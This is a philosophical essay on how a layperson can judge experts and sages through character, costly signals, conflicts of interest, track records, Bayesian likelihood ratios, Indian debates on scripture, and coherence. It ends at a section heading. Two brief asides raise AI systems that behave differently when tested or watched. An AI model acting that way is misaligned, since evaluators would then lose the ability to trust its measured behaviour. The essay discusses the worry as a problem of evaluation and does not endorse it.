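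Delusion is much harder to detect than greed or anger. The householder can see those two in how a man behaves, but he usually has to know the truth himself to see that a man is deluded. The Buddha adds that the monk's teaching is deep, and that a greedy, hostile or deluded person couldn't easily teach it. But he also says that the teaching is for the wise to experience, so the householder may not be able to tell whether it is deep or just obscure. Premise 5 therefore seems to be true of delusion.

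However, the Buddha relies on this evidence for less than Augustine would. Once the householder trusts the monk, he visits him, listens, remembers, thinks the teaching over, and after much effort sees the truth for himself. Until then, he should say "This is my conviction" without claiming that only this is true. Anālayo finds a similar order in the discourse on the inquirer, where watching and questioning the teacher give the pupil just enough confidence to try the teaching. Good character is then a reason to let someone teach you, which is different from deferring to him. Choosing a teacher requires little evidence, because the householder loses only a few afternoons if he chooses badly. But the miller has to answer the buyer by Sunday, which doesn't leave enough time to learn the subject first.

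### The professor and the goblet

Hermotimus's teacher would have quickly failed the Buddha's test. In Lucian's dialogue, Lycinus recalls seeing him drag a pupil before the magistrate by a coat around his neck over unpaid fees. The teacher was so angry that he would have bitten off the pupil's nose if friends hadn't stepped in. At the dinner that led him to cancel his lecture, he argued with an Aristotelian until midnight and won by hitting the man on the head with a goblet. Before going to sleep, he locked up the meat he had slipped to his servant at the table.

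Hermotimus replies that the pupil always pays late and that the professor only wants to keep his children out of poverty. This would be a fair defence of an ordinary tradesman, but Hermotimus has just said that philosophers give up wealth and never feel anger. Lycinus can therefore judge the professor by the school's own standard without knowing whether that standard is right. Sharpe considers this gap between words and deeds one of Lucian's main concerns.

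The goblet shows that the professor hasn't acquired the calm he teaches. It doesn't show that he misunderstands Stoic doctrine or that the doctrine is false. A doctor who smokes can be right that smoking kills. The professor's behaviour is more damaging than the doctor's because the professor claims that his knowledge transforms whoever has it.

When Hermotimus chose the Stoics, their dignified walk, decent clothes and short hair impressed him. Lycinus replies that this is a test for statues, and asks how a blind man could use it to choose a philosophy. He also tells how Momus, judging a contest between gods, criticised Hephaestus for making a man without windows in his chest to show his thoughts. But Lycinus concedes that the qualities of a soul show in conversation and in actions that match it, though only with difficulty and after a long time. He could therefore accept the Buddha's method,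 since he objects mainly to judging philosophers by their appearance.

### Honest people who are wrong

Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that a speaker's character inspires trust through good sense, good moral character and goodwill, and that false statements and bad advice come from lacking one or more of these. Someone without good sense may sincerely say something false, while someone without good character may know the truth and hide it. Watching how a man treats his neighbours mostly gives evidence about his morals and goodwill rather than his good sense. An honest man with a faulty almanac will give a miller the wrong date for an eclipse, while a card cheat who can do the calculation will give him the right one unless he has a reason to lie.

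Honesty helps us judge competence in one way, because an honest and careful person admits what he doesn't know. The Stoic sage, for example, withholds his assent when a matter is unclear. The stranger was asked to predict fifty years ahead and answered without hesitating, which probably outweighs the evidence of his good manners.

### Why practical wisdom is different

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* lists scientific knowledge and practical wisdom, which is good judgement about what to do, as separate ways of grasping the truth. Character matters more for questions of practical wisdom, such as how to live, than for scientific questions, such as those about eclipses.

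Pearson (2014), in *Courage and Temperance*, points out that Aristotle credits temperance with preserving practical wisdom. On this view, pleasure and pain can destroy a person's grasp of the "starting points" of action, the goals that make actions worth doing. A man who can't bear to lose money, for example, will see the sale of a mill purely as a question of money, and he may sincerely give bad advice about it. Vice can therefore damage a person's judgement about what to do, as well as his willingness to report it, though greed doesn't make an astronomer miscalculate an eclipse.

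The Stoics may have tied character even more closely to good judgement. Sharpe (2021), in *A Good Person for a Crisis*, argues against picturing the sage as someone who knows everything or has mastered a body of theory. In the ancient definitions he examines, philosophy is also the practice of a craft of living. This would explain why Seneca held up the statesman Cato as a model of the wise man, and why he admired Stilpo, who told the king who had captured his city that he still had all his property with him and had lost nothing. If wisdom is a craft of living, a person's life is its product. The miller might then judge that life as the master of a house judges the builder's work, though the master lives in the house and the miller would be judging someone else's life.

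The closer connection may make the reasoning circular again. Aristotle defines virtue as a mean between two extremes, and the history of philosophy on Ellopos quotes him as adding that the mean is "defined by reason, and as the wise man would define it". Generosity, for example, lies between meanness and waste, and the wise man determines where. If the miller must know where before he can call the stranger generous, he needs wisdom to recognise the virtue that was supposed to help him recognise wisdom. Angioni (2009), in *Notas sobre a definição de virtude moral em Aristóteles*, discusses the temptation to treat this definition as merely preliminary. But a more precise definition would help the miller only if he could apply it without being wise.

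The circularity is less strict than it looks, because people can recognise a thing without being able to apply its definition. They could identify gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. Similarly, the miller could see that the professor with the goblet was well past the mean without knowing exactly where the mean lies. People agree much less about cases near the mean, where an excellent man differs from a merely decent one. The miller can therefore rule out a bad adviser more easily than he can pick out the best one. He may still reject a wise man by mistake. Some ancient texts count Diogenes the Cynic among the sages, although he would have failed most towns' standards of decency.

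### What it costs to look wise

A pretender can easily grow a beard, so a beard is poor evidence that someone is a sage. A sign separates sages from pretenders only if a pretender would lose more by giving it than he would gain by being believed, while a real sage could accept the loss. Economists call this a *costly signal*. Fabricius's refusal of gold is a good example, because giving up gold is much harder for a greedy man than for one who doesn't care about money.

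Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every hundred strangers who claim to be wise, ten are wise, thirty sincerely believe it but are mistaken, and sixty are frauds. If all of them have beards, seeing a beard leaves the miller 10% confident that a stranger is wise. Now suppose a merchant secretly offers each of them 300 silver coins to recommend his worthless medicine. A fraud expects to make only 100 coins from his reputation in the town, so all but three of the frauds accept. The wise and the sincerely mistaken all refuse. The forty-three who refuse are ten wise men, thirty who are sincerely mistaken and three frauds.

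If the miller learns that the stranger refused, the probability that the stranger is a fraud falls from 60% to 7%. But the probability that he is wise rises only from 10% to 23%, while the probability that he is an honest fool rises from 30% to 70%. The miller can be fairly sure that the stranger isn't cheating him, but if he follows the stranger, he will probably be following a fool. To tell the wise from the honest fools, he would need a sign that sincerity alone can't produce, such as success in a test of ability.

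The refusal is also weaker evidence of wisdom when a good reputation is more valuable. Suppose that being known for honesty would bring a fraud a rich patron and 1,000 coins. He could then profit by refusing 300. If forty of the sixty frauds refuse, the probability that a stranger who refuses is wise is only 10 in 80, or 12.5%. Even Fabricius gained something, since Romans still admired him centuries later. He may have cared little for money and a great deal for fame, which is one reason the Buddha's question about fame is useful.

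A pretence is harder to keep up over a long period. Suppose that a fraud lets his greed show in one week out of twenty, independently of the other weeks. He has an 81% chance of getting through a month without a slip, but only a 7% chance of getting through a year. A year of watching would therefore expose most frauds of this kind, but not honest people with poor judgement. It would also miss a fraud who behaves well until enough is at stake, or only while someone is watching. There is a similar worry about AI systems that behave differently when tested.

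### Interests and bias

The miller can learn some things about a person's motives without watching him for a year. Goldman says that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about her rival, and no other relevant evidence, he should trust the rival more. If defendants in a certain kind of lawsuit regularly hire the same expert, she has a financial interest in testifying strongly for them, which can distort her beliefs even if she testifies sincerely. Goldman adds that an expert's interests are often among the easier relevant facts for a novice to find out.

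Suppose the stranger is in the pay of the minister who signed the treaty. He would then say that the treaty will hold whether or not he thought so, so his saying it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The miller should ignore this opinion, but he shouldn't conclude that the treaty will fail, since a paid man can be right. If the same man had predicted that the treaty would fail, his word would have counted for more than a neutral person's, because it could have cost him his salary. Similarly, in the research on cancer drugs that Goldman cites, studies sponsored by drug companies seldom reached unfavourable conclusions, so a reader should take notice when one does. Bias may not fully explain why these studies differ from those of nonprofit organisations, because companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs they already have reason to think will work.

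Finding no conflict of interest proves much less than finding one. The miller's granddaughter, for example, has no stake in the treaty but knows nothing about it. When both rival experts have something to gain, as they often do, the miller can use their interests to choose between them only if one clearly has more to gain.

Goldman is more worried about biases that run through a whole field. Feminist epistemologists have argued that a discipline that excludes some people's viewpoints may fail to gather certain evidence or to see why it matters. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may also exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. Teachers of wisdom also have a common financial interest. Stoics and Epicureans disagree about how to live, but they all earn more if people think they need a teacher to find out.

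If the miller learns before Sunday that the stranger is the buyer's cousin, he can disregard the stranger's opinion about selling without knowing anything about how to live. If he asks around and finds no connection, he has ruled out one way of being cheated, but the stranger may still be honest and foolish.

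## Track records and the step to questions no one can check

The miller might tell an honest expert from someone honest but incompetent by counting how often each has been right. Goldman thinks that a record of past answers may be the best evidence a novice can get. Such a record is also the clearest reply to premise 5 of the circularity argument, according to which a person can judge an expert for himself only if he already has the knowledge he came for.

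### The eclipse as a reply to premise 5

Suppose the stranger predicts the dates of four eclipses over several years, and the townspeople see each one happen on the predicted day. Goldman says that people in this position can infer that the stranger has some special way of knowing. They can't say exactly what it is, but presumably he has information that they lack and a method for using it. They can infer this without learning astronomy, so premise 5 is false about astronomy, at least for people who can wait to see whether the predictions come true.

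Luck is an unlikely explanation for a good track record because many questions have far more than two possible answers. A doctor has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to choose among indefinitely many series of steps. Somebody who guesses the date of next year's only eclipse has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a real astronomer is right 95% of the time, the astronomer is about 347 times as likely as the guesser to give the correct date. On a yes-or-no question, an expert is at most twice as likely as a guesser to be right.

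The stranger may have copied the dates from an almanac. If so, the townspeople have verified the almanac and can rely on him only for the years it covers.

Goldman adds that people with proven records can train others and say who else is competent, so a chain of endorsements can end with them. But he admits that novices only occasionally know the records of the experts in front of them. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each witness has been right.

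### Ten right answers

Suppose the stranger has answered ten yes-or-no questions correctly. An expert who is right 95% of the time gets all ten right with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.599. A pretender, who would have to toss a coin for each answer, does so with probability 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 613. If the miller initially thought there was a 1% chance that the stranger was such an expert, he should now put it at 86%.

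The ratio is this high only if a pretender would have had a one-in-two chance of being right each time. Suppose the stranger predicted that "a great man will fall before winter". Some minister, general or bishop falls nearly every year, and the townspeople will pick one afterwards, so a pretender would have seemed right almost as often as a prophet. The miller should therefore have the town clerk write down each prediction beforehand, along with what would show it to be wrong.

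The questions also have to be hard. If nine days in ten are dry in that valley, someone who always says "dry tomorrow" has about a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row. Ten correct forecasts of dry weather then have a ratio of only 1.7. But the percentage of correct answers can also make good experts look bad. Huang points out in *Track Records* that a top scientist may care only about extremely difficult questions, and so have a worse record than a lesser one. The miller should compare people on the same questions, or compare each person's record with how a guesser would have done on that person's questions.

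Finally, the miller has to count the failures. Suppose that 80% of people who catch a certain fever recover within a week without treatment, and that 90% of a good doctor's patients do. Each recovery then multiplies the odds that a doctor is good by 1.125 (0.9 ÷ 0.8), and each failure halves them. Nine recoveries and one failure together multiply the odds by about 1.4. If the doctor mentions only the nine recoveries, the miller will multiply them by about 2.9 instead. Goldman allows for recovery without treatment when he says that novices should see a treated patient or machine recover faster than untreated ones do.

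### The tipster with 1,024 customers

A reader's comment on Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *The General Factor Of Correctness* describes a swindle that produces a perfect record without any skill. In a version with convenient numbers, a tipster writes to 1,024 people. He tells half of them that a certain share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct forecast, and splits them in the same way. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row, and the tipster asks that person for money.

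Suppose she shows the letters to the miller. The scheme guarantees that somebody receives ten correct forecasts, and he would have heard the same story from whoever that was. The probability that he hears it is therefore 1 if the writer is a tipster of this kind, and about 0.6 if he is an expert who is right 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio of expert to tipster is 0.6, so the perfect record counts slightly against the writer.

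The woman's calculation is different. Any particular customer has only one chance in 1,024 of receiving ten correct forecasts from a tipster, so for her the ratio really is 613. But she should have started with much lower odds that the sender was an expert, because tipsters write to many more people than real experts do. If there is one expert with a single client for every tipster with 1,024 customers, a first letter is 1,024 times as likely to come from a tipster. Multiplying odds of 1 to 1,024 by 613 gives 0.6 to 1. The miller gets the same result if he starts by thinking an expert and a tipster equally likely.

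This can happen without a swindler. If 1,024 people with no skill each predict the winners of ten close two-candidate elections, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, and newspapers will interview whoever does. The stranger may have letters of praise from ten towns, but the towns where he was wrong had no reason to write him one. The miller should ask how many towns the stranger has visited before giving weight to the letters.

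### When everybody follows the best record

The tipster's customers see only part of his record. Huang found, using a computer model, that records can mislead even when everyone can see all of them, correctly marked.

In the model, a community of scientists tries to work out how often a coin lands heads. The true rate is one of six values between 0 and 1, and the scientists never learn which. Each tosses the coin once a round and revises her beliefs by Bayes's theorem, with random errors that are larger for some scientists than for others. She then mixes in the average opinion of the scientists with the best records so far. Some scientists give this average a lot of weight and others hardly any, and some consult only the top 5% while others consult the top half.

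A scientist's record is the average score of her predictions. If she expects heads 30% of the time, she scores 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, when the coin lands tails, and 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, when it lands heads. Huang ran the model 600 times for 100 rounds each. She compared it with a version in which the scientists rated one another by their records but formed their beliefs only from their own tosses.

In that version, the scientists whom others rated highly were soon the ones with the most accurate beliefs. When the scientists also learned from one another, their beliefs became less accurate on average, and a scientist's standing became a much poorer guide to her accuracy. According to Huang, this happens because the best early records are partly luck. The lucky scientists acquire a large following, and everybody's opinions move towards theirs. After that, it is hard to tell scientists apart by their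 records. Huang gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and two scientists who estimate that chance at 70% and 72%. Their expected scores differ by only 0.0004 a toss, and it takes about 2,100 tosses for the total difference to become as large as its typical chance variation.

Huang also tried two remedies. The scientists' accuracy improved greatly when they waited until the 51st round to consult anyone. It improved less when half of them chose whom to consult at random, because that half sometimes listened to people with poor records. It is also unclear why anyone would volunteer to do this, since each scientist does better by consulting the best.

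The model is very simple, and Huang says it doesn't show that the same thing has happened in any real science. She also discusses a more optimistic model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which people learn slowly whom to consult and see results only for those they did consult. Still, if everybody in the capital consults a certain forecaster, her result gives the miller reason to find out how long the man's record was when they started consulting him, and whether his rivals still make up their own minds.

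### Two experts with the same record

Suppose the stranger's record has no flaws. He wrote down his ten answers in advance, the questions were hard, nobody left out any failures, and he wasn't just the lucky one in a large crowd. But the miller wants to know about a treaty that is supposed to last fifty years, and none of the ten questions was like that.

Call someone a *general expert* if he is right 95% of the time on every kind of question. Call him a *local expert* if he is right 95% of the time where people can check the answers, and no better than a coin elsewhere. A local expert needn't be a fraud. People improve by finding out about their mistakes, and a man who forecasts tomorrow's weather does so every day, while a man who forecasts the next fifty years may never do so at all. (AI systems that developers train on tasks with checkable answers raise the same question.)

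The general expert and the local expert each get all ten questions right with probability 0.599. A perfect record favours either of them over a guesser by 613 to 1, but the likelihood ratio between the two experts is 1, so the record is not evidence for one over the other.

Suppose the miller starts with these probabilities:

| The stranger is | Before the record | Chance of ten right answers | After the record |
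|---|---|---|---|
| a general expert | 1% | 0.599 | 19% |
| a local expert | 4% | 0.599 | 78% |
| a guesser | 95% | 0.001 | 3% |

The miller should now expect the stranger's next checkable answer to be right with probability 94%, up from 52%. The probability that the stranger is right about the treaty rises only from 50% to 59%. The record helps a little because it almost rules out guessing. But the miller still thinks local experts are four times as common as general ones, and a thousand more correct answers of the same kind wouldn't change that, so the probability for the treaty would stay at 59%.

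More generally, let r be the share of general experts among all the experts, as the miller saw things before he looked at the record. However long the record grows, the probability that the stranger is right about the treaty can't rise above

0.95 × r + 0.5 × (1 − r)

This is 0.59 with r at 0.2, as in the table, and would be 0.86 with r at 0.8. The miller can't work out r from the stranger's ten answers. He needs some prior view of how far skill carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't.

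### From medicine to the Veda

Indian philosophers argued about this step in connection with scripture. The Nyaya school, which specialised in logic and the theory of knowledge, wanted to show that people should believe the Veda, the oldest Hindu scriptures, even on matters like heaven. Its founding text, in the English version that the blog ombhurbhuva (2020) quotes, compares the Veda with medicine and spells against poison, arguing that all three are reliable because their authors were.

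Vatsyayana set out the argument in more detail in a fifth-century commentary on this text. According to *Knowledge in Indian Philosophy*, he held that a trustworthy person needs direct knowledge of things, compassion for living beings and a wish to teach things as they are. He argued that people can see that the medicines work and that the spells remove poison, so whoever composed those parts must have had these three qualities. The same people composed the rest, so he concluded that the rest is also true.

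Vatsyayana at least explains why success in one subject should carry over to another, since knowledge and goodwill belong to the person. But the argument depends on the same people having written both the medical texts and the claims about heaven, and the medical writers could easily have been experts only in medicine. Even if the same people wrote both, a physician learns which herbs work by watching his patients, while no one can correct mistakes about heaven by observation. Some of the visible results are also doubtful. One passage recommends a sacrifice to anyone who wants to acquire a village, and it would help to know how many people performed it without acquiring one.

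The seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakirti saw that being trustworthy about medicine doesn't make someone trustworthy about rituals. He wanted to defend the Buddha's authority by a similar argument, with two changes. He allowed the inference only from the main part of a teaching to its secondary parts, and he took the teacher's motives into account.

Dharmakirti considered the main part of the Buddha's teaching to be the four noble truths, which concern suffering, its cause, its end and the way to end it. He thought people could establish these by perception and reasoning, without relying on the Buddha's word. If they are true, he argued, the Buddha knew about salvation and must have practised for many lives to learn so much. The Buddha wouldn't have needed so long just to save himself, so he did it for others, out of compassion. He also had nothing to gain by lying. People may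 therefore believe him on secondary matters they can't examine, such as the law of karma, by which actions in one life have results in later ones.

The first change improves the argument. Someone who has solved the hardest and most central problems of a subject has probably not got all its details wrong, whereas someone can get many details right and still miss the main point. The second change addresses lying but not honest error, since a compassionate teacher who understands suffering could still be mistaken about what happens after death. The step about many lives assumes that people are reborn, which is close to what the argument was supposed to support.

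Tillemans (1999), in *Scripture, Logic, Language*, explains how narrowly Dharmakirti confined such arguments. Dharmakirti divided things into those people can perceive, those they can't perceive but can prove by reasoning, and those beyond both, such as the heavens and the detailed workings of karma. He allowed appeals to scripture only about the third kind, and only if perception didn't contradict what the scripture taught about the first, reasoning didn't contradict what it taught about the second, and its statements about the third didn't contradict one another.

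Dharmakirti didn't regard the result as a strict proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he told people to rely on scripture about inaccessible things because they have no other way of knowing them, but he held that it "has no claim to certainty". For him, reason overrides the scripture of one's own school when the two conflict. Shakyabuddhi, an eighth-century commentator on his work, adds that people who want to set out on the spiritual path need scripture, but that it has no grounding in objective facts.

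This claim is more modest than Vatsyayana's and much easier to defend. A traveller at a fork, with nothing else to go on, does well to follow a guide who was right about the last ten turnings, even if r is low. But the lack of any other guide doesn't make this one more reliable, and the claim doesn't help someone who meets two guides with good records. In the ninth century Sadyajyotis argued for the god Shiva's authority in almost the same way: people had seen some of Shiva's words come true, so they should trust the ones they couldn't check. Hindus and Buddhists could each point to successes, yet they disagreed about the questions no one could check.

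Failure on checkable questions is stronger evidence against an expert's claims about uncheckable ones than success is for them. Aryadeva, an earlier Buddhist, reasoned that since other schools are mistaken about matters that inference can settle, they are also mistaken about matters it can't. That goes too far, since someone who is wrong about one thing can be right about another. But it is hard to see why anyone would be good only at the questions on which no one had ever been able to correct him. If the stranger does no better than chance on ten checkable questions, the miller can be fairly confident that the stranger has no special knowledge of the treaty.

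### Is there a general skill of being right?

How high to set r depends partly on whether people who are right about one subject tend to be right about others. Alexander calls this possibility a general factor of correctness, by analogy with general intelligence, which psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. His example is the view that people lived in the Americas before the Clovis culture, which archaeologists long took to be the earliest there. Some people held this view when it was fringe, and it now seems to be true. The question is whether we should take the economic advice of the economists among them.

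Alexander sees several ways the answer could look like yes without being very useful. Anyone can be right about most things by agreeing with the experts, so he would give points only for disagreeing with them and being right. A general factor might also turn out to be just intelligence or education. It might exist only because people with severe delusions are wrong about everything, which wouldn't help us choose among sensible people. Or it might be good *calibration*, meaning that things a person calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

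His own evidence comes from a survey of readers of the website Less Wrong, in which he compared people's opinions with a measure of calibration that he admits was improvised. Better calibrated people tended to believe more strongly in global warming (a correlation of 0.13) and to support immigration more (0.06). Both correlations are very weak. Even the larger one means that differences in calibration account for less than 2% of the variation in belief about global warming. Whether to support immigration is also partly a question of values, so it isn't clear that the better calibrated people were right about it.

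His better evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others asked a few thousand ordinary people to predict international events. The same small group kept doing better than everyone else, by more than chance could explain. One of them was a pharmacist who said she didn't know much about international affairs. According to a report Alexander cites, members of this group beat CIA analysts, who had classified information, by as much as 30%.

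The project shows that skill at one forecast can carry over to another on a different country or crisis. But Alexander notes that all the questions concerned international affairs, and he would like to see the same people predict sports results or the next space probe's discoveries. The project could also score only questions whose answers became known. The miller could reasonably trust one of these forecasters about whether the treaty will last the year, but he would have much less reason to trust her about whether it will last fifty years.

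Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality whom Alexander quotes, gives a reason to expect more. He imagines a shepherd trained to count sheep. If the shepherd can't count a few apples, he never really understood counting. Likewise, someone who understands why evidence matters in his laboratory should be able to weigh it elsewhere. This argument is persuasive about the part of a skill that consists of reasoning, but most experts also depend on knowing their subject. Yudkowsky himself thinks that many scientists reason no better than other people once they leave the laboratory, which is a reason to keep r low.

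### Ethics

In ethics there may be no checked answers on which to base a track record. A farmer can find out how good a weather forecaster is because he can see for himself whether it rains. Sarah McGrath argues that nobody has a similar independent check on whether a person's moral judgements are reliable. Someone who doubts his friend's moral judgements can only compare them with other moral judgements, which he may doubt for the same reasons.

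Michael Cholbi's "credentials problem" is roughly premise 5 restricted to ethics. The eclipse example doesn't refute it, because no comparable event lets everyone see who was right about an ethical question.

One could try to construct a moral track record from history. Some people condemned slavery when most of their neighbours accepted it, and almost everyone now agrees with them. But anyone who gives them credit for this is using his own moral beliefs to judge that they were right. That may be sensible, but their agreement with him isn't the kind of evidence that the eclipse provides.

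The miller also cannot judge the stranger's advice by whether he is glad ten years later that he took it, because ten years of owning little and wanting less may teach him to value what the stranger values. If nine in ten people who stay with any teacher for ten years end up glad that they did, whatever he taught them, the miller is about as likely to be glad after bad advice as after good. His gladness then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which makes it almost no evidence that the advice was good.

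The miller can better assess the factual part of the advice. Suppose the stranger has told twenty people that they would sleep better within a year of giving up a business, and eighteen of them did. If only half of such people usually sleep better, the stranger probably understands something about people and their businesses. The miller has good reason to believe that he would sleep better too if he gave up the mill. He still has to decide whether better sleep is worth giving it up, and the stranger's record doesn't cover that.

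### What strengthens the step

The miller can sometimes estimate r from questions that were once impossible to check but no longer are. Suppose the town archive holds fifty-year forecasts by ten people who all had excellent records on shorter questions. If eight of them did just as well on the long forecasts, the miller could put r at about 0.8. A perfect short record would then raise the probability that the stranger is right about the treaty to close to 86%. Ten cases is a small sample, and the archive may have kept only the forecasts the town was proud of. Still, these forecasts are evidence about r, which the stranger's own ten answers left open.

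The miller can also ask questions without revealing which of them he can check. Suppose he asks the stranger twenty yes-or-no questions about a distant port, and his cousin there has secretly sent him the answers to ten of them, chosen at random. Someone who makes an effort only when he expects to be checked will guess at all twenty, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting those ten right. Someone who always makes an effort, and who knows the port, will get them right about 60% of the time. He is therefore about 613 times as likely to do so as the guesser, whereas the two were equally likely to produce an ordinary record. Because the ten were chosen at random, the stranger's answers to them are also good evidence about his answers to the other ten. They are much weaker evidence about his answers on treaties, because the cousin could not have answered any question about the next fifty years.

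The best support for the step from checkable to uncheckable questions is an explanation that covers both. An astronomer uses the same tables to calculate next month's eclipse and the one in 2130. If the tables give the first correctly, that is a good reason to trust the calculation of the second, though nobody in town will live to see it. Huang's scientists similarly never learn how often the coin really lands heads, but they base their predictions of the tosses on their beliefs about this, so a long record of good predictions is evidence for those beliefs. Dharmakirti was looking for this sort of connection when he argued from the main part of a teaching to the rest.

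The miller can therefore ask the stranger how he reaches his answers. If the stranger correctly predicted the fate of ten short treaties by working out what each side would gain by breaking them, he can use the same method for this treaty, though it will become less reliable as new rulers with other interests take over. If he found the date of the eclipse in astronomical tables, he was right because of the tables, which contain nothing about treaties or whether to sell a mill.

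## Coherence within a doctrine and with one's own beliefs

Suppose the stranger says that his advice about the mill follows from a doctrine about how to live, which he learned from the Stoics. The miller can't check the doctrine against events, but he can ask whether its parts fit together, whether it fits what he already believes, and whether he would come to accept it if he studied it. People easily confuse these three tests because a doctrine that passes any of them seems to make sense, but a doctrine can pass one and fail the others.

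### A doctrine that fits together

In Cicero's *On Ends*, the statesman Cato explains Stoic ethics and says that nothing in nature or handicraft is so firmly put together. He challenges anyone to find a conclusion that conflicts with its premise, and claims that changing a single letter would shake the whole system. His listener agrees that the system is carefully worked out but won't yet say whether it is true.

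Cato then gives examples. He says reason has proved that moral worth is the only good, so the wise man must always be happy. The wise man is also richer than Crassus, who would never have crossed the Euphrates to start a war if he had lacked nothing. Even if these conclusions follow, they don't support the premise. A system that follows entirely from one claim is exactly as probable as that claim, so a miller who thinks that health and a dry roof are also good has no reason here to change his mind.

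Lucian makes a similar objection with the example of a poet who says there was once a man with three heads and six hands. If the poet's listeners accept this, he can add six eyes, three mouths eating at once and thirty fingers. They should have objected to the six hands, because once they have accepted those, they can't reasonably object to the thirty fingers. Lycinus says that Hermotimus accepted Stoicism in this way, without noticing that a thing "may be self-consistent and yet false".

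Lycinus also imagines someone who believes that twice five is seven and so concludes that four times five is fourteen. This example is less convincing, because anyone who does much arithmetic will eventually add five and five and get ten. A falsehood can be consistent with a few related claims and still conflict with other things its believer knows. Consistency is therefore better evidence for a doctrine that says a lot about matters people can check independently. A doctrine about how to live may say little about such matters, so it can be false and still run into few contradictions.

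### One speaker and several witnesses

People may overrate consistency because they are used to relying on it with witnesses. Suppose that one of the ten bridges on the road to the capital has washed away, and the miller has no idea which. Each traveller he asks names the right bridge 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If one traveller says it was the fourth bridge, the miller should think that 30% likely. If a second traveller, who hasn't talked to the first, also names the fourth bridge, the probability rises to 62%, and a third independent report raises it to 86%. But if the first traveller repeats himself twice, the probability stays at 30%.

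The same is true of different statements that fit together. Someone who has invented the broken bridge can easily add that the inn beside it was full and the ferryman was busy. If three people who had never met each supplied one of these details, the fit would be hard to explain unless the bridge really was down. The philosopher Erik Olsson argues in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement among reports makes them more probable only if they are independent and each has some credibility of its own. A single speaker's statements are not independent, since he can adjust each to fit the others.

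Consistency is still some evidence of expertise if a pretender would find it hard to achieve. Suppose a real expert gets through an hour of questions without contradicting himself 95% of the time, and a pretender who makes up his answers on the spot does so 30% of the time. An hour without a contradiction is then about 3.2 times as likely from the expert as from the pretender. But a pretender who has memorised a finished doctrine might do as well as the expert, and a consistent hour would then be equally likely from either. By Cato's time the Stoics had been working on their doctrine for about 250 years, so anyone who had learned it thoroughly could probably answer questions for an hour without contradicting himself.

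The miller can make the test harder by asking the same question twice, a month apart and in different words, or by asking about cases the Stoics never discussed. If the stranger contradicts himself, at least one of his answers is false, though the contradiction doesn't show which. He may still be a real expert who has changed his mind, so the miller should ask him about the contradiction.

### Agreement with what one already believes

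In Lucian's dialogue, Hermotimus thinks he can recognise the truth of Stoicism without studying the other schools. He says that someone who hears that twice two is four doesn't need to ask every mathematician whether it might be five. Lycinus answers that nobody disputes the sum, but Stoics and Epicureans disagree about the purpose of life. The Epicureans would say that their own answer is four and the Stoics' is five or seven.

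This is a good reply to Hermotimus's claim to be sure, but agreement might still be useful evidence. Suppose the miller asks the stranger yes-or-no questions on which he already has opinions of his own. He is right 60% of the time, a real expert is right 90% of the time, and a pretender tosses a coin. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the expert is no more likely to be wrong when the miller is. The miller and the expert agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

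0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The miller agrees with an expert 58% of the time and with the pretender half the time. One agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the stranger is an expert by 0.58 ÷ 0.5, or 1.16, and one disagreement multiplies them by 0.42 ÷ 0.5, or 0.84. An agreement and a disagreement nearly cancel out, so even if the stranger is an expert, it takes about 180 questions on average to raise the odds tenfold.

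The test improves quickly as the miller becomes more competent:

| The miller is right | He agrees with the expert | One agreement multiplies the odds by | Questions needed on average for tenfold odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 1 | no number is enough |
| 60% | 58% | 1.16 | about 180 |
| 80% | 74% | 1.48 | about 19 |
| 95% | 86% | 1.72 | about 8 |

If the miller is right only 40% of the time, he agrees with the expert on 42% of questions, so each agreement counts against the stranger. If he knew how bad his judgement was, he could treat disagreement as a good sign. But if he believes he is right 60% of the time, the odds he gives that a real expert is an expert will fall tenfold after about 60 questions on average, while the odds he gives a pretender will take about 180 questions to fall as far.

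This supports a weaker version of premise 5 of the circularity argument. The miller doesn't need the expert's knowledge to use the test, but he has to be right more often than chance and know roughly how often he is right. If he thinks his accuracy is equally likely to be 60% or 40%, one agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Marking an expert down for being right

Agreement with one's own beliefs is an awkward test of an expert, even for a fairly competent novice. Out of a hundred questions, a miller and an expert might both be right on fifty-four and both wrong on four. They disagree on the other forty-two, where the expert is right on thirty-six and the miller on six. The miller most needs an expert on those thirty-six questions, but if he judges by agreement, each of them lowers his estimate of the expert.

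The test also favors flatterers. A real expert would agree with the miller on twenty questions in a row only about once in 54,000 tries, while a flatterer who could guess the miller's opinions would do it every time. The miller was half inclined to live as the stranger recommends before he asked, and the stranger may have noticed. Someone who grew up in the same valley might agree with the miller nearly as often, without meaning to flatter him, because they share his mistakes.

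People seem to judge advisers by how often the advisers agree with them. *Psychology of advisor choice* describes an experiment in which the advisers were equally accurate and the participants never learned which answers were right. The participants were influenced more by the advisers who agreed with them more often. They may have been making sensible use of the only evidence they had, or they may just have liked hearing that they were right.

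*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) explores the idea that people can judge advisers better by taking their own confidence into account. A disagreement should count heavily against the stranger if the miller is 95% sure of his own answer, but hardly at all if he is barely leaning one way. This explains why an absurd answer can so badly damage trust in the person who gives it. In an example from *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006), a weather forecaster is confident that it will rain eggplants tomorrow, and her listener rightly concludes that she is crazy.

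Confidence-weighting works only if the miller is usually right when he feels sure. He could ask about millstones, but he would have to decide how far skill with millstones is evidence of skill at living. A record of correct predictions raises the same difficulty.

### Rating an adviser by one's own opinions

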